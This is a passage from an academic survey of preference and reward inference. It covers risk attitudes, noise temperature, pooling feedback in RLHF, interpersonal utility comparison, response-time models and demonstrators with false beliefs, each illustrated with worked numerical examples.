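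Singh and colleagues, extending earlier work by Majumdar and others, use *coherent risk measures* instead. The person considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each option by the worst average in the set. If the driver allows for jams on up to 62.5% of evenings, the bridge scores −2.5. Multiplying all the rewards by ten gives −25 for the bridge and −10 for the detour, so the preference stays the same. Because the attitude to risk no longer depends on the reward scale, Singh and colleagues can require the weights in the cost function to add up to one. However, these measures only cover attitudes from indifference to risk to extreme caution, so they cannot describe someone who seeks risk.

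Singh and colleagues tested the approach on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of training data per person, the risk-sensitive model predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral one, especially when a collision was possible. They assume that drivers know what might happen but not how likely it is, so a cautious driver may dislike risk or be unsure of the odds. Accurate traffic forecasts would help a driver who is unsure of the odds but might not change the mind of one who dislikes risk.

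A person's attitude to risk can also depend on what has already happened. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the task with a reward function and the attitude to risk with a utility function applied to the total return. They asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, and ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. No exponential utility can produce this pattern, whether λ is positive or negative, because exp(λ × past reward) multiplies every option equally and cancels. The choices were hypothetical, but the answers are evidence against both exact conditioning and its risk-averse counterpart.

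Lazzati and Metelli also show that two utility functions can both explain everything a person does in one environment but imply entirely different behaviour in another. Seeing the person's optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics and rewards would identify the utility function, but no observer could collect that much evidence. Their method also assumes that the observer knows the reward function and that the person makes no errors, so it doesn't separate risk attitude from noise. They leave learning the reward and the utility together to future work.

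### When more caution looks like less

Even with separate parameters, noise can hide a person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone chooses between a certain 5 euros and an even chance of 0 or 10, and their utility for x euros is (1 − exp(−mx))/m, where a higher m means more aversion to risk. If the softmax applies to expected utility at a temperature of 1, this person takes the certain 5 euros 62% of the time when m is 0.05, 73% when m is 0.3 and 62% again when m is 1. A very risk-averse person gets little extra utility from money beyond the first few euros, so the gap between the options shrinks and noise has more influence on the choice. An observer who saw a rate of 62% could not tell whether m was 0.05 or 1.

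*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) warns that this can distort estimates of risk preferences from noisy choices. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves that the problem is hard to avoid with the two most common utility functions in economics, one of which is the exponential. For some pairs of options, models that use them predict that the more risk-averse of two people will choose the gamble more often, even if their choices are noisy in different ways. The paper recommends utility functions that never produce such reversals.

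In this example, another solution is to apply the noise to the certain amount that the person values as much as the gamble, as the two-parameter model for the driver does. The person then takes the certain 5 euros 65%, 95% and 99% of the time as m rises from 0.05 to 0.3 to 1. The observer can then tell the three values of m apart, but only by assuming that the person's errors depend on differences in euros rather than in utility.

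## Pooling people, situations and feedback that differ in noise

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature for one person still ranks that person's options correctly, because the mistake multiplies every inferred reward by the same number. If the observer assumes one temperature for data from several people, situations or kinds of feedback, that number varies from source to source and the ranking can be wrong.

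Suppose a town can run either a bus or a tram for two residents. The careful resident, whose inverse temperature β is 3, prefers the bus by 1 unit of reward. The careless resident, whose β is 0.5, prefers the tram by 1 unit. Their preferences are equally strong, so neither vehicle is better overall. When asked to choose, the careful resident picks the bus 95.3% of the time, and the careless resident picks it 37.8% of the time. If the town asks both equally often and pools the answers, the bus gets 66.5% of them. An observer who fits a single reward to these answers with β set to 1 infers that the bus is better by log(0.665/0.335), or 0.69. Assuming a different positive β would change the size of this gap but not its sign.

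The pooled answers would split evenly only if the careless resident preferred the tram by 6 units, because 0.5 × 6 equals 3 × 1. When gaps are small, the probability of choosing an option is roughly 1/2 + β × gap/4, so the pooled answers reflect an average of people's gaps weighted by β. The effect of β levels off when people are very consistent, because the probability of choosing an option can't exceed 100%. For example, if the residents had βs of 30 and 5, the bus would get only 50.3%.

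### Equal noise, unequal strength

Pooling can also mislead when everyone is equally noisy. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which many people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits one reward to all the comparisons. Developers usually fit this reward with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the softmax for two options. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as that of a "mythical" user.

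Suppose six people in ten value answer A at 0.3 and answer B at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average value, 0.40 against 0.18. If everyone's β is 1, A wins 45% of comparisons, and the fitted reward correctly favours B. If everyone's β is 10, A wins 57%, and the fitted reward favours A. At a β of 10, people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, so a mild preference counts almost as much as a strong one. The choices at a β of 1 are noisier but more useful here, because their frequencies vary almost in proportion to the gaps in value.

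When each person makes only one comparison, as Gölz and colleagues prove, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility exceeds the method's own by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (exp(β) + 1)/(exp(β) − 1)

This limit is 1.08 at a β of 1 and 5 at a β of 10. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in comparisons, achieves it. At high β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and can be far worse if the trained model has to stay close to the original one.

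These results assume that everyone has the same β and utilities between 0 and 1. If β differs between people, a higher β is equivalent to larger utilities, so the guarantee covers, at best, an average that gives careful people more weight. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the approach to systems that can answer different groups differently. They guarantee that, within each group and under any pattern of noise, no fixed mix of answers would win many more comparisons than it loses against the system's answers. Only the step from comparisons to utility requires a common β. They tested their method using real ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. In the group each method served worst, the best fixed mix of coffees would have scored 1.08 times as high as their method and 1.28 times as high as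 Nash learning.

Asking people the same question repeatedly could reveal who feels strongly. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), a single Bradley–Terry fit treats disagreement as noise around a ranking that everyone shares. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of how often A is chosen over B overall, while asking one person again shows how often that person chooses A. If β is known, that frequency gives the size of the difference between the person's rewards for A and B. But the person has to decide afresh each time, and someone who remembers their last answer may just repeat it.

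### A unit for comparing people

Fitting each resident separately does not answer the town's question. At a shared β of 1, the observer infers a gap of 3 for the careful resident and 0.5 for the careless one, so the bus wins by 2.5. With the true βs, both gaps are 1 and the result is a tie. No answers from the residents could show whether they are equally noisy and one cares six times as much, or they care equally and one is six times as careful.

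This is the problem of *interpersonal comparison of utility*, which economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that anyone can solve without a universal scale. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider choosing one policy for many people by maximising the sum of their rewards. They object that doubling one person's rewards can change the chosen policy, even though that person's own best policy stays the same.

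The exponentiated-return model still faces this objection, even though doubling someone's rewards at a fixed β changes how they behave. The common unit comes from fixing β, and adding up people's rewards assumes that one unit matters equally to everyone, which no choice by the residents could confirm.

Measuring reward by the noise in people's choices resembles an 1881 proposal by the economist Francis Edgeworth, who suggested adding up pleasure across people in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. Using noise in this way gives more influence to people who notice small differences, have practice with surveys or have more time to answer, and it's hard to see why the town should care more about their journeys.

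Theorems about combining rewards do not provide the unit either. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) cites a result of the economist John Harsanyi to support adding up utilities with fixed weights. The outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the town, both the bus and the tram are Pareto-optimal, so the choice between them depends on the weights. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning each party's reward from the normative choice of how to combine them, and treats equal weighting as part of that choice. But equal weights have no definite meaning until the rewards share a unit. Helping whoever is worst off also requires a common zero.

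Alamdari and colleagues therefore recommend voting rules, which use only each person's ranking of policies. In the *Borda count*, a policy gets a point from each person for every alternative ranked below it. Because there are too many policies to list, Alamdari and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible policies that each person likes less than the one being scored. Using only rankings makes the reward scale irrelevant, but it also discards any evidence of how strongly people prefer one policy to another. For example, the town's vote would be a tie even if the tram were one resident's only way to reach a hospital.

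### People who differ in care

Giving more weight to consistent people makes sense when everyone shares the same reward. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit one set of rewards for all workers on a crowdsourcing platform and a separate β for each worker s:

p(s prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + exp(−βₛ(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

A β of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 someone who answers at random, and −1 someone who tends to pick the worse option. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards by giving them an average of 0 and a typical size of 1.

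Shejole and colleagues tested the method on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. A single Bradley–Terry fit ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and giving each worker a separate β raised this only to 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs, which probably partly explains why the gain was so small. On a smaller dataset about which of two passages was harder to read, separate βs raised accuracy from 68.04% to 69.59%, and an older method that also estimates each worker's reliability reached 70.02%. The difference was much larger when they added simulated spammers to the face data. With spammers making up as much as 44% of workers, accuracy fell least for the methods with separate βs and fell substantially for the single fit.

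Faces have true ages, so a worker who often disagrees with the others is probably making mistakes. The town's residents, however, disagree because they want different things. If we fit the same formula to their answers, setting β to 1 for the careful resident, the careless resident gets a β of −1/6. The model describes someone who likes trams as someone who likes buses and tends to choose badly.

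*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that such methods are designed to give less weight to inconsistent annotators. This improves the estimate when everyone is trying to judge the same quantity, such as age, but in a survey of values it reduces the influence of people who are tired, hurried or answering in a second language.

### Situations that differ in difficulty

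One person's temperature can also vary. Suppose the commuter is rested in the morning, with a β of 3, and prefers coffee to tea by 1. In the evening the commuter is exhausted, with a β of 0.5, and prefers a quiet carriage to a crowded one by 2. The log-odds of choosing the preferred option are 3 in the morning and 1 in the evening. An observer who assumes a single β concludes that coffee matters three times as much as the quiet carriage, when it matters half as much.

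Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β depend on the state, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to

exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

where the sum runs over the states along the trajectory. Behaviour depends only on the product β(s) r(s), so an observer watching one person cannot tell the two factors apart. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share one reward but are careless in different states. That assumption alone isn't enough. If everyone is half as careful at a certain junction, they all behave as if half as much were at stake there. Lerner also requires both β and the reward to be weighted sums of the same features, which excludes many such alternatives.

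In this formula, a low β shrinks a state's contribution to the return, so someone with a low β at a dangerous junction plans every route as though the junction were less dangerous. It doesn't mean that the person acts erratically there. For the model to describe someone who plans well but makes mistakes at the junction, β would have to multiply the values of the actions available there, as it does in the Boltzmann-rational model.

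The evidence for this approach is thin. In a small simulated grid world, Lerner recovered the reward and the βs of artificial demonstrators who followed the formula exactly. Lerner planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game but did not run them.

A teacher's care can also vary between features of the same situation. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might watch its distance from a laptop but forget its distance from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. A feature the teacher forgot then looks the same as one the teacher doesn't care about, because the product of β and weight is small for both. To tell them apart, Merker and colleagues look at how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and ask a language model which features are relevant to the task. The robot then discards what the demonstrations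 suggested about neglected features and asks the teacher to compare trajectories that differ in them.

In simulations, this improved the robot's behaviour after five questions by an average of 13.0% over a standard method, and by 30.8% in the best case. It also helped in a study with 12 people, but the researchers gave the robot the neglected features, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify them itself.

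### Feedback that differs in kind

Jeon and colleagues extend the softmax from demonstrations and comparisons to physical corrections and switching a robot off. A person who switches a robot off has preferred that it stand still after what it had done so far, rather than do what it was about to do. An observer can therefore multiply the probabilities of many kinds of feedback to learn a single reward, but needs to know how noisy each kind is.

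Suppose an observer thinks the bus is equally likely to be better or worse than the tram by 1. Each choice of the bus multiplies the odds that it is better by exp(β), and each choice of the tram divides them by exp(β). The commuter picks the bus in one direct comparison, where β is 3. In each of three demonstrations with a slippery joystick, where β is 0.5, the commuter's character ends up on the tram. The log-odds for the bus are 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 82%. If the observer uses one β for everything, the log-odds are β − 3β = −2β, which favours the tram for any positive β.

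In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measure β separately for each kind of feedback. They give a person a known reward to pursue, collect feedback and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. In simulated grid worlds, four known rewards with five pieces of feedback each were enough to estimate a β that worked about as well as the true one for inferring new rewards.

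Assuming a β of 1 instead did serious harm when the feedback was much noisier than that, while assuming too low a β did much less, as Bajgar and colleagues later also found for demonstrations. For example, a commuter who prefers the bus with a β of 0.5 picks the tram 38% of the time. After seeing the commuter pick the tram once, an observer who assumes too high a β of 3 is 95% sure that the commuter prefers the tram, while an observer who knows the true β is only 62% sure.

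A low estimate can still do harm if the observer decides which feedback to ask for. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. An observer that assumed 1 for both underestimated how much comparisons would reveal, so it asked worse questions. Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when both have the same low β. A noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas for a comparison the observer can choose a pair of trajectories that reveals a lot.

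Ghosal and colleagues also had seven people give comparisons and demonstrations for five known rewards, with deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Estimating β from four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the observer could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

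A measured β is useful only if it carries over to other rewards. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was similar across rewards, and using it helped. For simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the best-fitting β varied across rewards, and using it was no better than assuming β = 1.

### Lowering β for answers that look biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and gives every comparison its own β:

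β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls once D exceeds θ. In the well-known Linda problem, people read about an outspoken former student activist, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The language model would give a high D to that answer and a low D to the correct one.

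Horter and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on questions designed to provoke such biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training with the adjusted βs, a language model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. After training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it was right less than 2% of the time.

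The fixed values of β all failed because three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer and a fixed β only rescales the reward. If the correct labels have a β of 1, the fitted reward favours the correct answer once the β of the biased labels falls below 1/3.

This formula no longer describes how anyone chooses, because β depends on which answer the person picked. Suppose the correct answer is better by 1, with a β of 1 for people who pick it and 0.1 for people who don't. The correct answer then has a probability of 73.1% and the other answer 47.5%, which add up to more than 100%. The βs are weights on the evidence, and the language model that judges the answers sets them.

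The results depended heavily on this judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of right answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%, the share was at most 1 point higher. These questions had correct answers, so the researchers could check the judge. On questions of value, the judge might lower the β of people whose answers simply differ from its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret people's answers only where psychologists have long documented errors.

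### Scale tests in economics

Economists faced the same problem when they combined surveys about hypothetical choices with records of real ones, which usually differ in noise. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test that became standard. The analyst fits a model to each group separately, then fits the groups together with the same tastes and one extra parameter for the difference in scale. If the joint fit is almost as good, the groups may differ only in scale. A second step tests whether their scales differ at all.

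Suppose three groups of travellers choose between journeys that differ in time and price:

| Group | Effect of a minute | Effect of a euro | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.50 | 12 euros |
| B | −0.04 | −0.20 | 12 euros |
| C | −0.04 | −0.50 | 4.80 euros |

B makes the same trade-offs as A, with every effect 0.4 times as large, while C has different tastes. An analyst who looked only at the effect of a minute would wrongly conclude that B and C care equally about time.

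The test does not show whether travellers in group B make noisier choices or care less about both time and money. In 2017, Stephane Hess and Kenneth Train made a similar point about models of individuals. The test would not help the town either, because no positive scale factor can turn a preference for the bus into a preference for the tram.

### Ways to fix the scale

To compare the residents, the observer needs information or assumptions beyond their choices between bus and tram. The table shows what the observer would conclude with different methods if a calibration task gave the correct βs and a one-euro discount changed the log-odds by 1 for the careful resident and by 0.1 for the careless one.

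| Method | Careful resident's preference for the bus | Careless resident's preference for the tram | Total favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same β of 1 for both | 3 | 0.5 | Bus |
| Calibration task | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Money | 3 euros | 5 euros | Tram |
| Equal ranges, two options | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Equal ranges, with walking | 1 | 0.2 | Bus |
| Response times | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Measuring β with *calibration tasks*, as Ghosal and colleagues do, means assuming that people are as careful about their own rewards as about points in a researcher's game, and that a point matters equally to every player. Ghosal and colleagues note that getting people to adopt a reward that isn't theirs can be hard, and they leave other ways of measuring β to future work.

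With *choices with known stakes*, every preference can be measured in a common currency, so each person's β cancels. Adding up the results assumes a euro is worth the same to everyone, but it usually matters less to rich people, who will pay more for the same benefit. In the example, the tram wins only because money matters less to the careless resident. Using minutes of waiting instead would favour people with time to spare.

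*Equal ranges* set each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, as Alamdari and colleagues do for policies. β cancels here too. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so someone who barely cares counts as much as someone whose job depends on the outcome. The result can also change with the list of options. Suppose the survey adds walking, which the careful resident likes exactly as much as the tram, and the careless resident's log-odds for the bus against walking are 2. The careless resident's range in log-odds is now 2.5, so their preference for the tram over the bus shrinks to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The bus wins, even though walking is not one of the proposals.

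*Response times* can help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a common psychological account of quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold a for one option or −a for the other. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at an average rate v. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time,

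log-odds of the preferred option = 2av

average response time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If the drift v equals the reward gap, then 2a is β, so careful people are those who wait for more evidence. The careful resident takes 1.36 units of time on average and the careless resident 0.06. Someone with the careful resident's threshold and a gap of only 1/6 would choose as inconsistently as the careless resident but take 2.2 units of time. The observer could therefore tell a hasty person from one who hardly cares.

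*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimates preferences from the ratio of the average choice to the average response time. In the drift-diffusion model, with choices coded as 1 and −1, this ratio is v/a. Together with the log-odds, it gives both v and a. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in 2021 that response times can sometimes reveal which option a person prefers without assuming anything about the shape of the noise, as long as stronger preferences lead to faster decisions.

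Even a perfect timing model could not show which residents care more, because multiplying the drift, the threshold and the noise by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times. Setting the noise to 1 for everyone is again a choice of unit, and doing so would make a person who thinks quickly seem to care more.

The method is more promising within one person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add useful information when preferences are strong but little when they are weak. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a method that tolerates small errors in the timing model. In experiments on image preferences, it did significantly better than methods that used only choices.

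In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume only that each annotator answers faster when their preference is stronger, and they never compare times between annotators. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry fit to do equally well. But it performed poorly with real response times from 227 people comparing texts. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the annotators also had to rate the answers and explain their choices, which lengthened the recorded times.

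Replacing response times with the level of agreement among four annotators worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over a Bradley–Terry fit. But agreement indicates the strength of a preference only when people want the same thing. Two devoted bus riders and two devoted tram riders would split evenly, and the method would treat the choice as if it hardly mattered to any of them.

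## Demonstrators who act on false beliefs

An observer who knows a person's temperature exactly can still infer the reverse of that person's preferences if the person is wrong about what their actions will lead to. Such a person can plan carefully, choose consistently, and always end up with the outcome they like less.

### Slips and false beliefs

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let B(s′ | s, a) be the probability the person believes. If the person knows T and their mistakes are only slips in choosing, they choose actions with probability

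p(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q_T(s, a)), with Q_T(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + V_T(s′)]

where ∝ means "proportional to", the sum runs over next states, and V_T(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′. If the person has false beliefs, B replaces T throughout:

p(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q_B(s, a)), with Q_B(s, a) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + V_B(s′)]

The second formula still allows for slips, and it reduces to the first when the person's beliefs are accurate.

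Suppose someone who wants noodles for lunch can go to a café or to the pub next door. The café sells only sandwiches, but a sign in its window advertises noodles, and every day the staff apologise that they have just sold out of them. The pub serves noodles, but this person has always assumed that it sells only sandwiches. They go to the café on 100 days out of 100 and eat a sandwich, each time expecting that the café will have noodles the next day.

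If noodles are worth 5 more than a sandwich and the temperature is 1, the belief formula gives the café a probability of 99.3% each day and gives the unbroken record a probability of 51%. The slip formula gives the café a probability of 0.7% each day and gives the record a probability of about 1 in 10²¹⁷. An observer who knows both menus, and assumes the person does too, will therefore conclude that the person prefers sandwiches, not that the person slipped 100 times.

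### Why no temperature corrects the error

Suppose the person had gone to the pub once by accident and to the café the other 99 times. The inferred preference for sandwiches would be α log 99, which is 4.6 at an assumed temperature of 1 and 0.46 at 0.1. Lowering the assumed temperature shrinks this preference, but no positive temperature turns it into a preference for noodles. The same is true if every visit was to the café, provided a prior keeps the estimate finite.

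We can see why by writing the person's beliefs into the log-odds. Let c be the chance of noodles that the person expects at the café, d the chance they expect at the pub, and n the reward of noodles over a sandwich. Then

log-odds of the café = β × (c − d) × n

The true chances are c = 0 and d = 1, so c − d is −1, but the person believes it is +1. For this choice, the false belief has the same effect as a negative temperature. A negative temperature would correct the inference about lunch, but it would also reverse what the observer infers from every choice the person makes with accurate beliefs. Letting β vary by state, as Lerner does, would allow a low β at the café, but that would only weaken the wrong conclusion unless β were negative.

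More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the person prefers noodles by 5 or sandwiches by 5, and assumes a temperature of 100, so that people pick the dish they prefer only 51% of the time. Each visit to the café multiplies the odds in favour of sandwiches by exp(0.05). The observer is 73% sure that the person prefers sandwiches after 20 visits, and 99.3% sure after 100. The error grows because the false belief pushes every choice the same way, whereas independent slips in both directions would average out.

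The person in this example is certain but wrong. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) instead considers people who know that they are uncertain, and finds that their preferences can even be easier to identify.

### How much a small error about beliefs can matter

The person at the café is completely wrong about both menus, but Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong belief can greatly distort the inferred reward. If the demonstrator plans with dynamics that differ at all from the ones the observer assumes, there is no guarantee that the STARC distance between the inferred and the true reward is below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. A wrong temperature, by contrast, leaves the distance at zero.

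Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around, so that someone who walks off the right side reappears on the left. The demonstrator thinks the floor is slippery: a step to the right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. In fact the floor is dry and every step goes where the person aims it. Consider two rewards with this structure:

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
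|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On a slippery floor, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under either reward, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Both rewards therefore produce the same behaviour in someone who believes the floor is slippery. On the dry floor, going right is better under one reward and going left is better under the other. Even an observer who knew what the person believed could not tell from their behaviour which reward they had, or which way to send them.

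Few people have a reward like the second one, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case. They suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is not one of them.

They prove a similar result for the discount factor. Suppose a walker can go straight to a destination or stop at a bench on the way. Add 0.9x to the reward for reaching the bench and subtract x from the reward for leaving it one step later. The two changes cancel for someone with a discount factor of 0.9, but they give someone with a discount factor of 0.8 a bonus of 0.1x for stopping, which outweighs everything else if x is large enough.

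Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they also begin with a negative result. They prove that when actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations, one can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. For certain rewards, the constructed demonstrator is a billion times more likely than the observer assumes to pick from a tiny interval around the number the observer saw. If the interval is narrow enough, this barely changes the demonstrator's overall behaviour.

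Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely, because someone would have to design the bias around the very data that the observer collects. For more natural demonstrators, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average relative entropy between true and assumed behaviour

The constant k measures how sharply behaviour identifies the reward. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

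For false beliefs, they bound the relative entropy in turn by

2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and the assumed probabilities of the next state. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to 1,000 × Δ. A total difference of 0.01 therefore allows a relative entropy of 10. In the café example, where the person has both menus backwards, the relative entropy is only 4.9. The bound shows that the error shrinks to zero as the person's beliefs approach the truth, but it's too loose to show that a small error in belief is harmless.

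Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a simulated agent chose between a nearby stopping point and a distant goal reached by a path lined with lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time but underestimated this risk, so it set out for the goal too readily. As its belief became less accurate, its behaviour moved further from what the observer assumed and the error in the inferred reward grew, but without sudden jumps.

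Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. The players tended to account poorly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the observer a series of player models ranging from near-optimal to the imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the better the observer inferred the reward.

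Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between rewards, assume that a single reward fits the data best, and leave log-concavity largely unexamined. The lander experiment also had only one unknown, the horizontal position of the pad, so the kind of ambiguity in the grid example could not arise. The two results are compatible because a small mistake about beliefs can be disastrous when the observer knows almost nothing about the reward, but is safer if nearly all of it is already known.

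Larger mistakes about the demonstrator also impair inference in ordinary cases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than the biases did. In one case, the simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to the nearer of two rewards because the other was out of sight. The observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearer reward could not be much smaller than the other, although the person had never compared them.

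### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

One remedy is to treat the person's beliefs as another unknown. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by their rewards, their initial beliefs, their noise level and the way they discount the future. They use Bayes' rule to find which combinations explain the observed actions. Their simulated people discount *hyperbolically*, so they may plan to resist a temptation and then give in when it is close, and only some of them foresee this.

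In one example, someone takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. They may instead have wanted the vegetarian café all along and avoided the direct route because it passes a doughnut shop, or they may just have wandered. The method assigns a probability to each explanation. The path suggests a strong liking for noodles if the person was confident that the shop was open, but gives no information about that liking if they knew it was closed.

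To apply the same approach to the original café, suppose the observer gives an 80% chance that the person knows the menus and a 20% chance that they have them backwards, and considers preferences of 5 for noodles and 5 for sandwiches equally likely. Someone who knows the menus and prefers sandwiches behaves exactly like someone who has the menus backwards and prefers noodles. After the first few visits, the observer has ruled out the other two combinations and is 80% sure that the person prefers sandwiches, and this is still 80% after 100 visits. Including beliefs stops repeated visits from making the observer more certain of the wrong answer, though it does not produce the right one here.

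Evans and colleagues compared their method with human judges. They asked 40 people to explain the walk past the noodle shop and 31 to explain another walk, which ended at a doughnut shop. For each walk, the method's three most likely explanations matched those of the judges, with false beliefs and simple preferences rated above temptation. In a further test, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once. The method assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the vegetarian café, and 54% of the judges thought the same. This is weak support because the margin of error was seven percentage points. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards of comparison.

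In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) extended joint estimation to problems too large for exact calculation, such as controlling simulated robots. They note that a high reward is hard to tell apart from a falsely optimistic belief about where an action leads. Both make the action look valuable to the person, as n and c − d do in the café formula. A reward of 10 with a belief gap of 0.5 predicts the same choices as a reward of 5 with a belief gap of 1.

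To separate them, Wei and colleagues use a prior that favours people with accurate beliefs:

prior weight of a belief = exp(λ × Σ log B(s′ | s, a))

where the sum runs over everything that happened in the data, and a higher λ expresses more trust in the person's knowledge. At the café, the data contain 100 visits without noodles, so believing in a chance c of noodles gets a weight of (1 − c)^(100λ). For c = 0.9, that is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when λ is 1 and 0.1 when λ is 0.01. Any positive λ therefore favours the explanation that the person knows the menus and prefers sandwiches. When λ is 0, the two explanations tie.

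The prior makes sense for experts at a task, the case Wei and colleagues had in mind. Their main finding is that a high λ produces robust policies, because the learner then optimizes for the worst case where data are lacking. On standard robot-control tasks, their methods outperformed the best existing ones that learn from recorded data. But those tests measured the performance of the learned policies, which can be good even if the inferred reward and beliefs are both wrong, provided the errors cancel.

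### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Suppose a friend asks the person at the café to fetch some noodles, and the person goes to the café. The observer knows what the person is trying to get, so the choice is evidence of what they believe. If the person cared about the errand as much as about their own lunch, they would go to the café 99.3% of the time if they had the menus backwards and 0.7% of the time if they knew the menus. The odds that they have the menus backwards therefore rise from 1:4 to about 37:1. The observer can then reinterpret the 100 lunches and conclude, with 97% confidence, that the person prefers noodles.

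Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It first learns the person's beliefs from tasks whose rewards the observer knows, then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In the first stage, it searches for the beliefs B and action values Q that minimise

−Σ log p(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ (Q(s, a) − expected value of r + γV(s′) under B)²

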